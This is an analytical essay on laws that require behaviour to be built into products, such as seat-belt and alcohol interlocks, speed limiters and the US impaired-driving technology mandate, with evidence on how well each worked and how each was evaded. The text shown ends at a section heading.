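# Laws That Build Behaviour into Technology: What Worked, What Was Evaded, and What It Suggests for AI

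## What it means to require behaviour by design

A design mandate is a law that requires manufacturers to build a product so that it performs, blocks, records or allows certain actions. It differs from a law on how people may use the product. In the United States, Congress has required digital audio recorders to limit the copying of copies, televisions to be able to block programmes by rating, and telephone networks to allow police wiretaps. Other mandates have covered car ignitions, truck speeds and engine exhaust. Legislators now require or propose similar measures for artificial intelligence (AI), including shutdown controls, labels on generated content and location checks in chips.

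### A speed limit and a speed limiter

A speed limit is a rule on conduct. A driver whose car can reach 180 km/h has to keep it below 50 in town, and police, cameras and fines give the driver a reason to comply. A speed limiter (called a governor in older texts) is a device that caps a vehicle's speed, and a law requiring one in every new car is a design mandate.

Intelligent speed adaptation (ISA) systems tell drivers the local speed limit or hold the car to it. *Would those who need ISA, use it?* (Jamson, 2006) describes an experimental system that, when engaged, held the car to the limit without anyone having to catch the driver speeding. A laptop in the boot stored the limit for each stretch of a test route and compared it with the car's speed, measured by the wheel sensors. Below the limit the car drove normally. When the driver tried to exceed it, the system retarded the ignition to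 reduce engine power, then progressively cut the fuel. If the car was still too fast, for instance on a downhill stretch, the system gently applied the brakes.

The two laws also bind different people. A speed limit binds every driver, while a limiter mandate binds a fairly small number of car makers, whom an authority can check before their cars reach the road. Authorities usually do this through type approval, which requires a maker to have a product model officially certified as meeting a standard before selling it. The authority tests examples of the model and relies on the maker to build the rest the same way.

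The usual argument for working through the product is that it costs less than policing behaviour directly. Burk (2005) points out in *Legal and Technical Standards in Digital Rights Management Technology* that no state could afford a police officer on every road, and a speed bump slows traffic for much less. But carmakers pass the cost of a safety device on to buyers, and neither group may want to pay for a benefit that seems remote, so the device may never appear unless the state intervenes. A mandate is the most direct intervention, but Burk lists others. Courts or legislatures can make manufacturers liable for injuries in cars without the device, or make owners liable, and insurers can then offer discounts to those who fit it. He thinks these routes may be better than a mandate because they let firms compete to make the device cheaper or better.

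### Design as a form of regulation

Legal scholars took up the question in the late 1990s, when many people thought no government could control the internet. Reidenberg (1998), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that law was only one source of rules on a network, because the technology's capabilities and its designers' choices also "impose rules on participants". He wanted policymakers to recognise and use these rules. Kaminski (2023) concludes from this that people and institutions outside the law create much of what regulates technology, so anyone drafting a law for it has to understand and engage with them.

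Lawrence Lessig made the better-known version of the argument in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He says four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", by which he means the physical world as people find it or have made it. On a computer network, software and hardware take the place of architecture. Law can act on a person directly or through the other three. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements that make smoking less respectable, or order manufacturers to reduce the nicotine, which is the only one of these measures that is a design mandate.

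Lessig also notes that law threatens punishment after an act, whereas architecture, such as a brick wall, constrains people as they act. He cites the American mandates on recorders, televisions and telephones as examples of legislators changing a technology to regain control they had lost or gain control they had never had. He expected makers to respond with designs that neutralise the law, and called the result an arms race. These examples show that governments can regulate through design, which Lessig calls a "possibility claim". Judging how often such rules achieve their purpose requires evidence from particular devices.

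He proposed two tests for such rules: whether the government's role is visible, and whether the rule reaches further than its purpose. For example, a browser setting that identifies the user as a minor would help keep children away from online pornography and do little else. A digital identity card that certifies age, citizenship and name would also serve that aim, but it would let governments sort people by citizenship for purposes that nobody had debated.

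In *Regulation by Software*, Grimmelmann (2005) argues that software is not much like a wall because it has four traits of its own: it works by strict rules, people may be unable to see how it works, they cannot ignore it, and it can fail suddenly. The risk of sudden failure matters a good deal for design mandates because a flaw in a program, unlike a hole in a wall, is present in every copy.

### Rules that nobody notices

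Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, raises a more basic objection in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*. Tien asks readers to imagine a neighbourhood where drug dealers use coin payphones because nobody can trace the calls. Someone then removes the phones. This takes away an option from the dealers and everybody else who used those phones, without forbidding anything or threatening a penalty. A visitor who cannot find a payphone is inconvenienced but does not know that a policy is the cause. Even a resident who suspects a policy may not know whether the city or the telephone company made the decision.

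Tien contrasts this with an ordinary legal rule. A legislature publishes the rule, the police have to detect breaches, a prosecutor has to accuse someone in public, and an agency has to fund enforcement. People can argue about the rule at each of these steps, and they may get it amended or repealed if it produces unjust results. The missing payphone has its effect without anyone being prosecuted, so these occasions for argument never arise.

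Tien also worries about rights that depend on habit. American constitutional law protects privacy partly according to what people reasonably expect. When the Supreme Court held in 1967 that a call from a phone booth was private, it relied on the caller having shut the door. Tien asks whether the protection would have applied if the government had persuaded telephone companies to build booths without doors. His main real example is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to be able to deliver a wiretap target's calls. Ten years later, in a petition to the communications regulator, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and other agencies argued that a company that charged its customers for the cost of compliance should not be allowed to describe the charge as federally mandated.

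Tien cites the legal scholar Neal Katyal, who thought the worry about transparency overstated, since informants and undercover officers are hardly transparent either. Tien concedes that much ordinary law is obscure to the average person. Tien's objection also fits some devices far better than others. As Lessig remarks, nobody believes that nature put the speed bump in the road. American drivers in the 1970s noticed when their cars would not start until they buckled their seat belts, and Congress soon repealed that mandate. Callers, by contrast, cannot hear any difference when a telephone exchange is built to allow wiretaps. Public pressure therefore seems to correct a mandate only when the device annoys people, so a mandate may last because it is good or because hardly anyone knows about it.

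### What the device does

Built-in constraints do one or more of four things.

Some constraints *block* forbidden behaviour. Examples are a limiter and an interlock, a mechanism that keeps a machine from operating until a condition is met. Blocking doesn't depend on the user's goodwill, but it makes errors more serious. A false alarm, in which the constraint acts although the forbidden condition is absent, can leave a sober driver stranded.

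Others *warn*. An advisory speed system displays the limit but leaves the driver to choose the speed. This helps people who break a rule because they don't know it, but does little about drivers who know the limit and dislike it. The first group may be large. Jamson cites a 1980 finding that 26% of drivers in urban areas did not know the speed limit, and that these drivers went faster than the rest.

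A device can also *record*, which doesn't itself prevent an act but makes it easier to punish afterwards. In Tien's example, the authorities could have replaced the coin phones with credit-card phones. The dealers could still have called their customers, but each call would have left a trace. Finally, a product can *give a third party access*, as CALEA requires of telephone networks. The user can do everything they could before, but someone else gains a power over them.

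Blocking devices vary in how much room they leave for judgement. *Regulation by Design* (Prifti, Morley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 174 articles on built-in rules in digital technology and separated "hardcoding", rigid rules that execute more or less automatically, from "softcoding", rules that respond to context and leave the user some choice. Several of the legal scholars it covers warn that rigid rules can leave people with less legal protection. A rigid device makes only the exceptions its designer foresaw, whereas a traffic officer can wave on a driver who is rushing to hospital and a court can refuse to enforce an unfair contract.

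The common compromise is an override, which the maker provides for temporarily suspending a constraint. Studies of speed limiters define "voluntary" and "mandatory" differently, so a "mandatory" limiter may have an override in one study but not in another. The British report *Speed Limit Adherence and its Effect on Road Safety and Climate Change* uses "voluntary" for a speed control that is on by default but that the driver can override at will, and "mandatory" for one without that option. Jamson's "voluntary" system works only if the driver engages it, and her "mandatory" kind usually includes an emergency opt-out.

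### Who defeats a constraint

An override is a way to set a constraint aside that is part of the design. Circumvention is defeating a constraint in a way that its designers or the law did not intend. Tampering is circumvention by physically or electronically altering the product. A driver who buckles the seat belt and then sits on it has circumvented a seat-belt interlock without tampering.

Three parties may defeat a built-in behaviour. One is the *user*, who gains from defeating it whenever the device stops something they want to do. Users have the product in their hands and plenty of time, but each works on only one unit, and many never try. Lockton, writing on what he calls architectures of control, observes that apathy and a fear of meddling with an expensive purchase may hold people back.

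A maker gains from evading a constraint that adds cost, spoils performance or puts off buyers. A maker who cheats is more dangerous than any single user who does, because one decision affects every unit sold and the maker knows how the authority will test. Makers can also undermine a constraint without breaking the law outright. Lessig notes that software firms could publish interfaces that make a mandated control easy to evade, or release their source code, which would let users reject the government's part of the design.

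An *outsider*, who neither made the product nor owns it, may sell a bypass tool, publish a method or break in for profit. Outsiders matter mostly because they enable users to bypass constraints themselves. A method that took an expert months to develop may take a user five minutes to apply once it is online. Anti-circumvention laws, which forbid defeating a technical constraint or supplying the tools to do so, are largely a response to the supply of such tools and methods. Mandated access raises a different problem, because an outsider who finds an entrance built for the police would want to use it rather than disable it.

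Who gains from removing a constraint affects where the pressure to remove it will come from and which remedies might work. Penalties for tampering don't stop a manufacturer from cheating, and factory inspections don't prevent the sale of tampering tools abroad. The easiest case is a constraint that nobody gains by removing. For example, the long earth pin on a British plug opens a guard over the socket's live terminals, and householders have no reason to want the guard gone. The hardest case is probably a constraint that both the customer and the maker would prefer to be without, because only the regulator wants it to work, and the regulator is absent when the product is in use.

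### Estimating the effect

A simple piece of bookkeeping, this reference's own, keeps the possible losses apart:

effect = share of units fitted × share working correctly × share left active × reduction in harm when active

Suppose a device prevents 40% of some harm when active. Suppose also that 90% of fitted units work correctly and users leave 80% of them switched on. The law applies only to new products. Each product lasts 20 years, and every year owners replace one-twentieth of all products in use, including those made before the law took effect.

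| Years after the mandate | Share of units fitted | Reduction in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 25% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 14.4% |
| 20 | 100% | 28.8% |

A device that might be expected to remove 40% of the harm removes about 7% after five years and never reaches 30%. Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them limits the total effect. If users left only 40% of units active instead of 80%, the device would remove 14.4% of the harm after twenty years, no more than it would remove after ten years with 80% active. Because replacement is slow, old units may also go on enforcing a rule for years after its repeal.

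The formula counts only harm avoided, so any harm from false alarms must be counted separately. It can understate the benefit, because a speed-limited car also slows the traffic behind it. But it is probably more likely to overstate the benefit seriously. Multiplying by the share of devices left active is accurate only if all users are equally dangerous, and the people who switch a safety device off may well be the ones it was meant for.

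Suppose that 20% of users cause 60% of the harm and that all of them switch the device off, while everyone else leaves it on. The share left active is still 80%, but those users cause only 40% of the harm. The reduction after twenty years is therefore 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 14.4%, half of what the formula gives. The formula should instead weight users by the harm they cause, replacing the plain share with the sum of *h* × *a* over all users, where *h* is a user's share of total harm and *a* is the fraction of the time that this user leaves the device active. The two measures agree only when dangerous users switch the device off as often as careful ones.

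There is some evidence that riskier drivers switch off safety devices more often. Jamson reports that Leonard Evans found in American crash statistics that the more severe the crash, the less likely the driver was to have been wearing a seat belt, a pattern he called "selective recruitment". In Jamson's own two studies, drivers used a voluntary limiter for roughly half of their driving time, and in the road study those who admitted to enjoying speeding used it less. The studies had only eight drivers on the road and ten in a simulator, so their results are suggestive at most.

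According to Ainslie (2009), in *ISA a panacea for speeding*, a report for two government advisory bodies estimated that mandatory speed control in every British vehicle would reduce injury accidents by up to 29%, and voluntary control by 12%. If the two estimates differ only in how much drivers use the system, the voluntary version would be on for about 41% of the injury accidents it could prevent.

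## Interlocks that stop a car from starting

For about a year in the 1970s, the United States required new cars not to start until the driver and any front passenger had fastened their seat belts. Congress forbade the requirement in 1974, after some drivers disabled the device and others complained to their representatives. Interlocks that test the driver's breath for alcohol have lasted much longer, but the authorities order them only for people convicted of drunk driving. In 2021 Congress called for every new car to have a system that stops impaired drivers, but no rule requires one yet.

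### How the seat-belt interlock worked

American cars had come with seat belts since the late 1960s, but only 12 to 15% of people wore them, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). No state required people to wear them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal car safety standards, preferred "passive" restraints such as air bags, which work without any action by the occupant. These weren't ready, so the agency looked for a way to get people to buckle up in the meantime.

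From January 1972, carmakers that did not fit passive restraints had to install a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone put the car in gear while a front-seat occupant was unbelted. Nearly all makers chose the buzzer. Its sensor could detect only whether the belt was buckled or pulled out, so drivers soon learned to silence it permanently by buckling the belt once and tucking it behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it so that it could not slide back into its reel.

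The interlock, which became compulsory for 1974 models on 15 August 1973, countered both tricks by checking the order of events. One sensor registered that someone had sat down, and another registered that the belt was latched or had been pulled out by more than four inches. A logic circuit accepted the belt signal only if it came after the seat signal, so a belt that was permanently buckled or knotted did not count. The circuit kept the starter from working until this sequence was complete for each occupied front seat. If a driver unbuckled on the road, a warning sounded but the engine kept running.

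The circuit could not detect whether anyone was wearing the belt. A driver could sit down, pull out a few inches of belt and clip it there, or disconnect the wiring. The seat sensors were also unreliable. A heavy bag of groceries on the passenger seat could register as an unbelted passenger and stop the car from starting. Drivers also had to buckle up just to move the car a few metres up the drive.

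### Belt use with and without the interlock

NHTSA imposed the rule with very little testing. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, in which Cohen and Brown (1973) fitted rental cars with different systems and compared how often drivers wore their belts. Once the cars were on the road, two larger counts compared belt use across model years, Robertson (1975) at 138 sites in six urban areas and Westefeld and Phillips (1976) in 19 cities.

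| Study | No system | Light and buzzer | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Brown, rental cars | 23% | 49% and 51% (two versions) | 56% |
| Robertson, 138 sites | 23% (1972 cars) | 25% (1972 cars), 28% (1973 cars) | 59% (1974 cars) |
| Westefeld and Phillips, 19 cities | not compared | 28% (1973 cars) | 67% (1974 cars) |

In the rental cars, the buzzer raised belt use nearly as much as the interlock did, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. In privately owned cars, the buzzer had almost no effect, probably because an owner has to live with the buzzer and can silence it by knotting the belt once, while few people bother to disable one in a car they will soon return. So the interlock's advantage in private cars probably came less from its power to stop the car than from the sequence check, which made the easy tricks useless.

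Belt design also changed between model years, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the interlock. Robertson found that 7% of drivers of 1973 cars wore both the lap and the shoulder belt, compared with 48% of drivers of 1974 cars. Better belts may account for some of that rise. In Cohen and Brown's trial, for example, the interlock cars had a shoulder belt that drivers could not detach from the lap belt. But total use rose from 28% to 59% between consecutive model years, which is too large an increase for belt design alone to explain.

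Westefeld and Phillips found that belt use in the 1974 cars later declined as many owners disconnected the interlock or found ways round it, and these drivers never formed the habit the device was meant to instil. In the earlier rental trial, a third of the drivers in each group had said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. Even in Robertson's count, 41% of the drivers of interlock cars were not wearing a belt.

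### Repeal, and what belt-use laws achieved

The House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 against the interlock, and the ban became law on 27 October 1974, just over fourteen months after the requirement took effect. The law barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Carmakers could still fit interlocks, but the American industry was wary of doing so.

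From February 1975, new cars needed only a warning light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical justification for that length. Westefeld and Phillips tested the new reminder in 818 modified rental cars, making 5,429 observations of drivers leaving Phoenix airport. They found that 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts with the reminder and 12.8% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The most effective version in their study retained the interlock's sequence check and kept the light on until the driver buckled up.

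NHTSA then returned to passive restraints, which led indirectly to laws requiring people to wear seat belts. In 1984 the Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, ordered car makers to phase in air bags or automatic belts, but said the government might drop the order if states covering two-thirds of the population passed belt-use laws by April 1989. Car makers therefore lobbied heavily for these laws. The states missed the deadline and the air bags came anyway, but by 1992 belt-use laws covered 93% of Americans.

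Belt-use laws regulate conduct. Under them, observed belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in the early 2000s, and NHTSA's surveys now put it at about 91%. The Transportation Research Board credits most of the increase up to 2004 to the laws and well-publicised enforcement. Enforcement mattered, with use averaging 80% in states where police could stop a driver merely for being unbelted and 69% in states where they first needed another reason. Belt use also averaged six percentage points higher in states with penalties of $30 or more than in states with lower ones.

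In the long run, requiring people to wear belts did far better than requiring interlocks, but it worked much more slowly. The country took ten to fifteen years to reach the level of belt use that the 1974 cars reached almost at once. Belt laws also had advantages that the interlock lacked, because belts became more comfortable and people gradually accepted that they worked. An interlock introduced in 1994 might have caused much less anger, since most drivers would already have been wearing their belts and would never have noticed it.

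Belt-use laws have trouble with the same people as the interlock did. In the early 2000s, about 75% of people on the road wore belts, but only about 40% of drivers in severe crashes did, which fits the selective recruitment that Evans described. People who never wear belts, roughly 4% of drivers in a survey from that time, also drink more and commit more traffic offences.

NHTSA still cannot require a belt interlock. Congress lifted the eight-second limit on reminders in 2012, and in January 2025 the agency issued a rule requiring longer front-seat warnings and new rear-seat ones, with compliance dates of September 2026 and September 2027. Carmakers had already gone further voluntarily. Ford introduced an intermittent chime and light that lasted up to five minutes, and early research found that it increased drivers' belt use by 7%. Since 2019, General Motors has sold cars with an optional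 setting that keeps an unbelted driver from shifting out of park for about 20 seconds. Drivers can simply wait it out, which may be why few people have tried to defeat it.

### Breath tests for convicted drivers

An alcohol interlock is a breath tester wired to the ignition. Before starting the car, the driver blows into a handset, where a fuel cell measures the alcohol. The car will not start if the reading is above a set point, commonly 0.02 grams per decilitre, a quarter of the usual American legal limit of 0.08. The device records the result, and a service centre downloads the log at regular visits and passes violations to the court, probation office or licensing authority.

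An obvious way to evade the interlock is to have a sober friend blow into it. To prevent this, the device requires further breath tests at irregular intervals during the trip, so the friend would have to come along, and many models photograph whoever is blowing. A failed or missed retest is logged and sets off the horn or lights, but it does not stop the engine, because a sudden loss of power in traffic could cause a crash.

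The best evidence on reoffending comes from a randomised trial in Maryland, reported in *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers with Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (1999). Beck, Rauch and colleagues assigned nearly 1,400 repeat offenders either to an interlock programme or to the state's ordinary treatment and monitoring. In the first year, 2.4% of the interlock group committed another alcohol-related traffic offence, compared with 6.7% of the other group. In the second year, after the interlocks were removed, the groups did not differ significantly.

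Elder and colleagues (2011) found the same pattern when they reviewed 15 studies in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*. Offenders with an interlock were typically 67% less likely to be rearrested for drunk driving than comparable offenders without one, most of whom had suspended licences. After the interlock was removed, the rates were similar again. Most of these studies were not randomised, and offenders who agree to an interlock may already be more careful people. But the randomised Maryland trial found an effect of about the same size, so the effect during installation is probably real. The device seems to block drunk driving without changing offenders' habits, much as the belt interlock failed to create a habit of buckling up.

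The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) uses a different measure. MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) counts how often interlocks stopped a drinker from starting a car. The number shows that offenders keep trying, but it is a poor guide to crashes avoided, because some of those drivers would have got home safely, and others may have waited an hour and tried again or borrowed another car.

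The effect of interlocks on deaths across a whole state is harder to establish. Many states at first ordered them only for repeat offenders or drivers with very high alcohol readings, and later extended them to everyone convicted. Kaufman and Wiebe (2016), in *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States*, found 4.7 alcohol-related crash deaths per 100,000 people a year in states that had made this change, about 15% fewer than the 5.5 in states that had not. McGinty, Tung and colleagues (2017), in *Ignition Interlock Laws*, used longer-run data from 1982 to 2013 and found a 7% drop in fatal crashes involving a driver over the limit.

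The smaller figure is easier to believe. Federal crash records show that fewer than one in ten drunk drivers in fatal crashes had a recent drunk-driving conviction. Even if every convicted driver had a perfect interlock, the device itself could hardly prevent 15% of the deaths. In practice, many offenders avoid installing one, often by saying they have no car. The rest of the reduction would have to come from the prospect of an interlock deterring first offences, or from other things the stricter states were doing at the same time. Both are possible, but neither study can cleanly separate them from the effect of the device.

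### An order to equip every car

Most drunk drivers who kill someone have no recent conviction, so a device required only for offenders would not stop most of them. To reach the others, Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, enacted on 15 November 2021, directs the government to require "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in all new passenger vehicles. The system may monitor the driver's performance, measure blood alcohol against the 0.08 limit, or do both. If it detects impairment, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

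It must also work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any action by the people in the car. MADD's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Fact Sheet* (2023) stresses that this rules out the interlocks described above, which a driver has to blow into. Passive sensing makes the technology tolerable for sober drivers, who would otherwise have to take a breath test on every trip. It also makes the engineering much harder, because the sensor has to distinguish the driver's breath from that of any drunk passengers.

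NHTSA had until 15 November 2024 to issue a final rule. The law allows up to three more years if the agency cannot write a standard that meets the general requirements of car safety law, and then gives carmakers two to three years to comply. In January 2024 the agency published an advance notice, a request for information that comes before a proposed rule, and received more than 3,000 comments. In it, NHTSA named unsolved problems, including false positives and the difficulty of telling one kind of impairment from another. A camera may detect drooping eyelids, for example, but the driver could be drunk or could be tired after a night shift.

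The deadline passed without a proposal. In that case, the law requires NHTSA to report to Congress at least once a year, and NHTSA was late with those reports too. It sent *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) on 13 December 2024 and didn't send the next report until February 2026. That report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), finds no material change since the earlier one and gives no date for a rule. NHTSA gives three main reasons for the lack of a rule.

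No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. A public-private programme has been developing breath and touch sensors since 2008, and several states are testing its breath sensors in official vehicles. Camera systems are spreading, but most detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. NHTSA knew of only one announced effort to bring camera-based alcohol detection to production cars.

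Testing is a less obvious obstacle. American safety standards have to be objective enough for a maker to know in advance whether a car will pass, and it isn't practical for an agency to certify cars by testing them with drunk people. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's exhalation, but it still has to validate the device and has no production sensors to try it on. To test systems that judge behaviour, it would need a standard imitation of drunk driving, which is much harder to build.

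Refusing to start is simple, but it is harder to decide what the car should do if the driver passes the limit after setting off, as alcohol drunk just before the trip enters the blood. NHTSA warns that stopping a car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. Alcohol interlocks avoid this by sounding an alarm and leaving the punishment to a court, but a system that no court oversees can't do this.

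### How many sober drivers it would stop

NHTSA uses an estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States, or about 622 million a day. If the system wrongly stopped one sober driver in a thousand, there would be about 620,000 false alarms every day. NHTSA also uses a figure of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If each episode was one trip, about one trip in 1,800 had a drunk driver.

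The table uses those two figures and assumes, generously, that the system catches every drunk driver.

| Sober trips wrongly stopped | False alarms a day | False alarms a year | Share of all stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 622,000 | 227 million | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 62,000 | 23 million | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) | 6,200 | 2.3 million | 98% |

Even at an error rate of 0.1%, almost two-thirds of the drivers the system stopped would be sober, because sober trips far outnumber drunk ones. Someone who drives three times a day would be wrongly stopped about once a year.

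NHTSA estimates that 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers missed. This looks too low. If 99.9% accuracy means one error per thousand trips, there would be 227 million errors a year, based on the trip figure in the same report. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the mandate, argued that even one false alarm in 10,000 would disrupt millions of trips and that the agency should strive for 100% accuracy. Its arithmetic is right, but no safety device could be 100% accurate, and the better question is how many false alarms are worth accepting for each life saved.

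In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving a driver over the alcohol limit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, estimates that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year once every car had it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that is roughly 23,000 false alarms for each life saved. NHTSA puts the cost to society of a traffic death at $14.1 million, so the benefit would equal the cost if each false alarm cost the driver about $620. Most people would pay much less than that to avoid a ten-minute delay, though someone driving a passenger to hospital or fleeing a wildfire might pay far more.

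By this calculation, even a rather inaccurate system might be worth having, but the calculation ignores the price of the equipment. The estimate of 10,000 lives is about 80% of all the deaths in question, so it can be right only if few sensors break and few owners disable them. False alarms would give owners a reason to disable the device, as the 1974 interlock did, and drivers who drink would presumably be among the most eager to do so.

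The calculation also assumes that errors fall on drivers at random. A sensor is most likely to be wrong near the limit, and wrongly stopping someone at 0.07 is a smaller injustice than stopping someone who has drunk nothing. A second test would help if errors were independent. If each test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, two errors in a row would happen once in a million trips, or some 227,000 times a year across the country. But if the cause is a faulty sensor or a drunk passenger, the second and third tests will probably be wrong too.

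### The fight over the "kill switch"

Opponents call the technology a kill switch and have tried repeatedly to cut off its funding. The first attempt failed in the House by 201 votes to 229 in November 2023, according to Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars* (2023). A second, by Thomas Massie of Kentucky, failed by 164 to 268 on 22 January 2026, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House* reports that Republican support fell from 199 votes to 160, and that 57 Republicans voted against the second attempt.

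Others have tried to repeal the section outright. The No Kill Switches in Cars Act was still in committee in February 2026, according to NCTCOG's *US Bills Report* (2026). That April, Chip Roy of Texas submitted a one-sentence repeal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (Roy, 2026).

Opponents of the rule had their first success in June 2026, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment to deny the rule funding, as Moran (2026) reports in *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision to End Biden-Era Auto ‘Kill*. One of the amendment's three sponsors was a Democrat. Under the amendment, the Secretary of Transportation "may study" the technology instead. The committee then approved the transport spending bill containing the amendment by 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026).

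In its response to the vote, MADD (2026) points out that section 24220 does not authorise the government to shut cars down remotely, track them or collect drivers' data. That is correct. The car itself would make the decision, so the term "kill switch" is misleading if it suggests an official with a button. MADD's case is weaker on privacy, because section 24220 doesn't forbid data collection or limit what makers may store or sell. NHTSA could write such limits into the rule, and MADD has offered to work with members of Congress on privacy.

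The funding ban had not become law by the start of December 2026. Instead of finishing the annual spending bills, Congress passed a temporary measure that keeps transport programmes running until 11 December (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). On 30 November, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another temporary measure was the most likely next step. Section 24220 therefore remains in force, but five years after it passed there is still no rule to put it into effect. In late October, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), written by a critic of the mandate, noted that NHTSA had not even formally proposed one. If the agency issued a final rule now, carmakers would have until at least the end of 2028 to comply.

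### Everyone, or people a court has singled out

The alcohol interlock for offenders is in some ways the cruder device. It requires a breath test before every trip, interrupts the driver on the road and may take photographs. Yet it has lasted for decades, and NHTSA supports it as proven. The belt interlock lasted about a year, and the passive alcohol system is not yet in any new car on sale.

Part of the explanation is that a mediocre sensor is good enough when a constraint targets people who are more likely to break the rule. Suppose that convicted drivers are over the limit on one trip in a hundred. If a device wrongly stops one sober trip in a thousand, the driver will be over the limit on about 91% of the trips it stops. To match that figure among all drivers, the device would have to wrongly stop sober trips about eighteen times less often.

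Supervision is another difference. Nobody checked whether the interlocks in 1974 cars were still connected, so an owner could cut a wire without risking a penalty. An offender who does the same can be caught when a service centre reads the device's log, and a court can then take away their licence. Several states are now trying this arrangement on speeding, by ordering limiters for repeat offenders. Extending it to all drivers would be very expensive, since somebody would have to check well over 200 million vehicles.

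A targeted constraint is also easier to justify and contest. The driver has been in front of a judge, knows why the device is there and usually knows when it will be removed. This answers much of Tien's complaint about rules that take effect without anyone being accused. Convicted drunk drivers are also a small and unpopular group, whereas the belt interlock annoyed new-car buyers in general, and 339 members of the House voted against requiring it.

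Because these interlocks are fitted only to offenders' cars, they can't prevent a driver's first drunk trip, or the many later ones before the police happen to catch the driver, and their effect ends when they are removed. Only a universal device could prevent most of the 12,429 deaths, and it would have to do so while hardly ever inconveniencing the people who make the other 99.9% of trips.

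## Speed limiters in trucks and cars

In 1923, voters in Cincinnati, Ohio, decided whether to require every car in the city to have a governor that limited its speed to 25 mph. Cars were killing about 100 people a year there, and drivers mostly ignored the speed limits. According to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, one businessman, who had hit a small boy with his car in 1915, paid for the entire $1,392.66 campaign in favour. The opponents raised $7,365.50 from some 2,200 donors, had the support of almost every civic organisation in town, and won by 92,427 votes to 14,012.

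Many of their warnings were about property values and lost trade, but two were practical. Visitors' cars would not have governors, so the law would keep visitors out of the city. A governor also controls only the engine, so a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill faster than the limit. A law that covers a whole country or continent largely solves the first problem, but coasting still gets around most truck limiters today.

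### Trucks with a fixed top speed

A fixed limiter holds a vehicle to one maximum speed, whatever the limit on the road. In a modern truck, the engine's computer calculates the speed from how fast the wheels or drive shaft turn. As the truck nears the set speed, the computer reduces the fuel until the engine produces only enough torque to hold that speed. Someone can tamper with the limiter by changing the stored maximum, or by entering a tyre size that makes the computer underestimate the speed.

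A 1992 European directive required speed limiters in heavy trucks and large buses. According to its preamble on EUR-Lex, an engine powerful enough to pull a loaded truck uphill can also drive it on flat roads faster than its brakes and tyres are built for. According to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, ministers expected the directive to cap trucks at 56 mph and coaches at 65 mph, and planned to let only approved centres seal the limiters against tampering. In 2002 the European Union (EU) extended the requirement to all goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and to smaller buses.

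The effect on crashes is hard to find in the data. Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013), which the European Commission ordered, compared the few available records of traffic speeds and found no clear change from the directive. Its statistical analysis of accident risk was also inconclusive, mainly because the data were poor. The study then modelled the effect using assumed speeds with and without limiters and known relationships between speed and crashes. It estimated that limiters prevented 9% of fatal motorway accidents involving heavy vehicles and saved about 50 lives a year. Such a model will show a benefit whenever it assumes that limiters reduce speeds, so the result indicates how large the benefit might be but is not independent evidence that there was one.

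Trucknews' *Pushing the Limit* cites a 42% fall between 1991 and 2002 in the accident rate of articulated trucks, all of which had limiters. But it acknowledges that other factors, such as growing congestion, may have contributed, and it gives no comparison with similar trucks without limiters.

Tampering seems to have been a minor problem in Europe. The people Transport & Mobility Leuven interviewed did not regard fraud as a concern, although it was a concern in studies from outside the EU. All the member states that answered the survey, 63% of the total, said they regularly checked compliance, mostly at the roadside or in annual vehicle tests. Slower trucks also use less fuel, which probably helps because it gives the haulage companies that own them a reason to keep the limiters working even if the drivers would like to be rid of them.

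Since 2009, Ontario has required most large trucks to have a speed limiter set to no more than 105 km/h. A truck driver, Gene Michaud, challenged the law, arguing that drivers sometimes have to accelerate to get out of danger. In 2015 the province's Court of Appeal accepted that the cap could put drivers at risk in some situations, but upheld it because it improved safety overall.

### The American rule that never arrived

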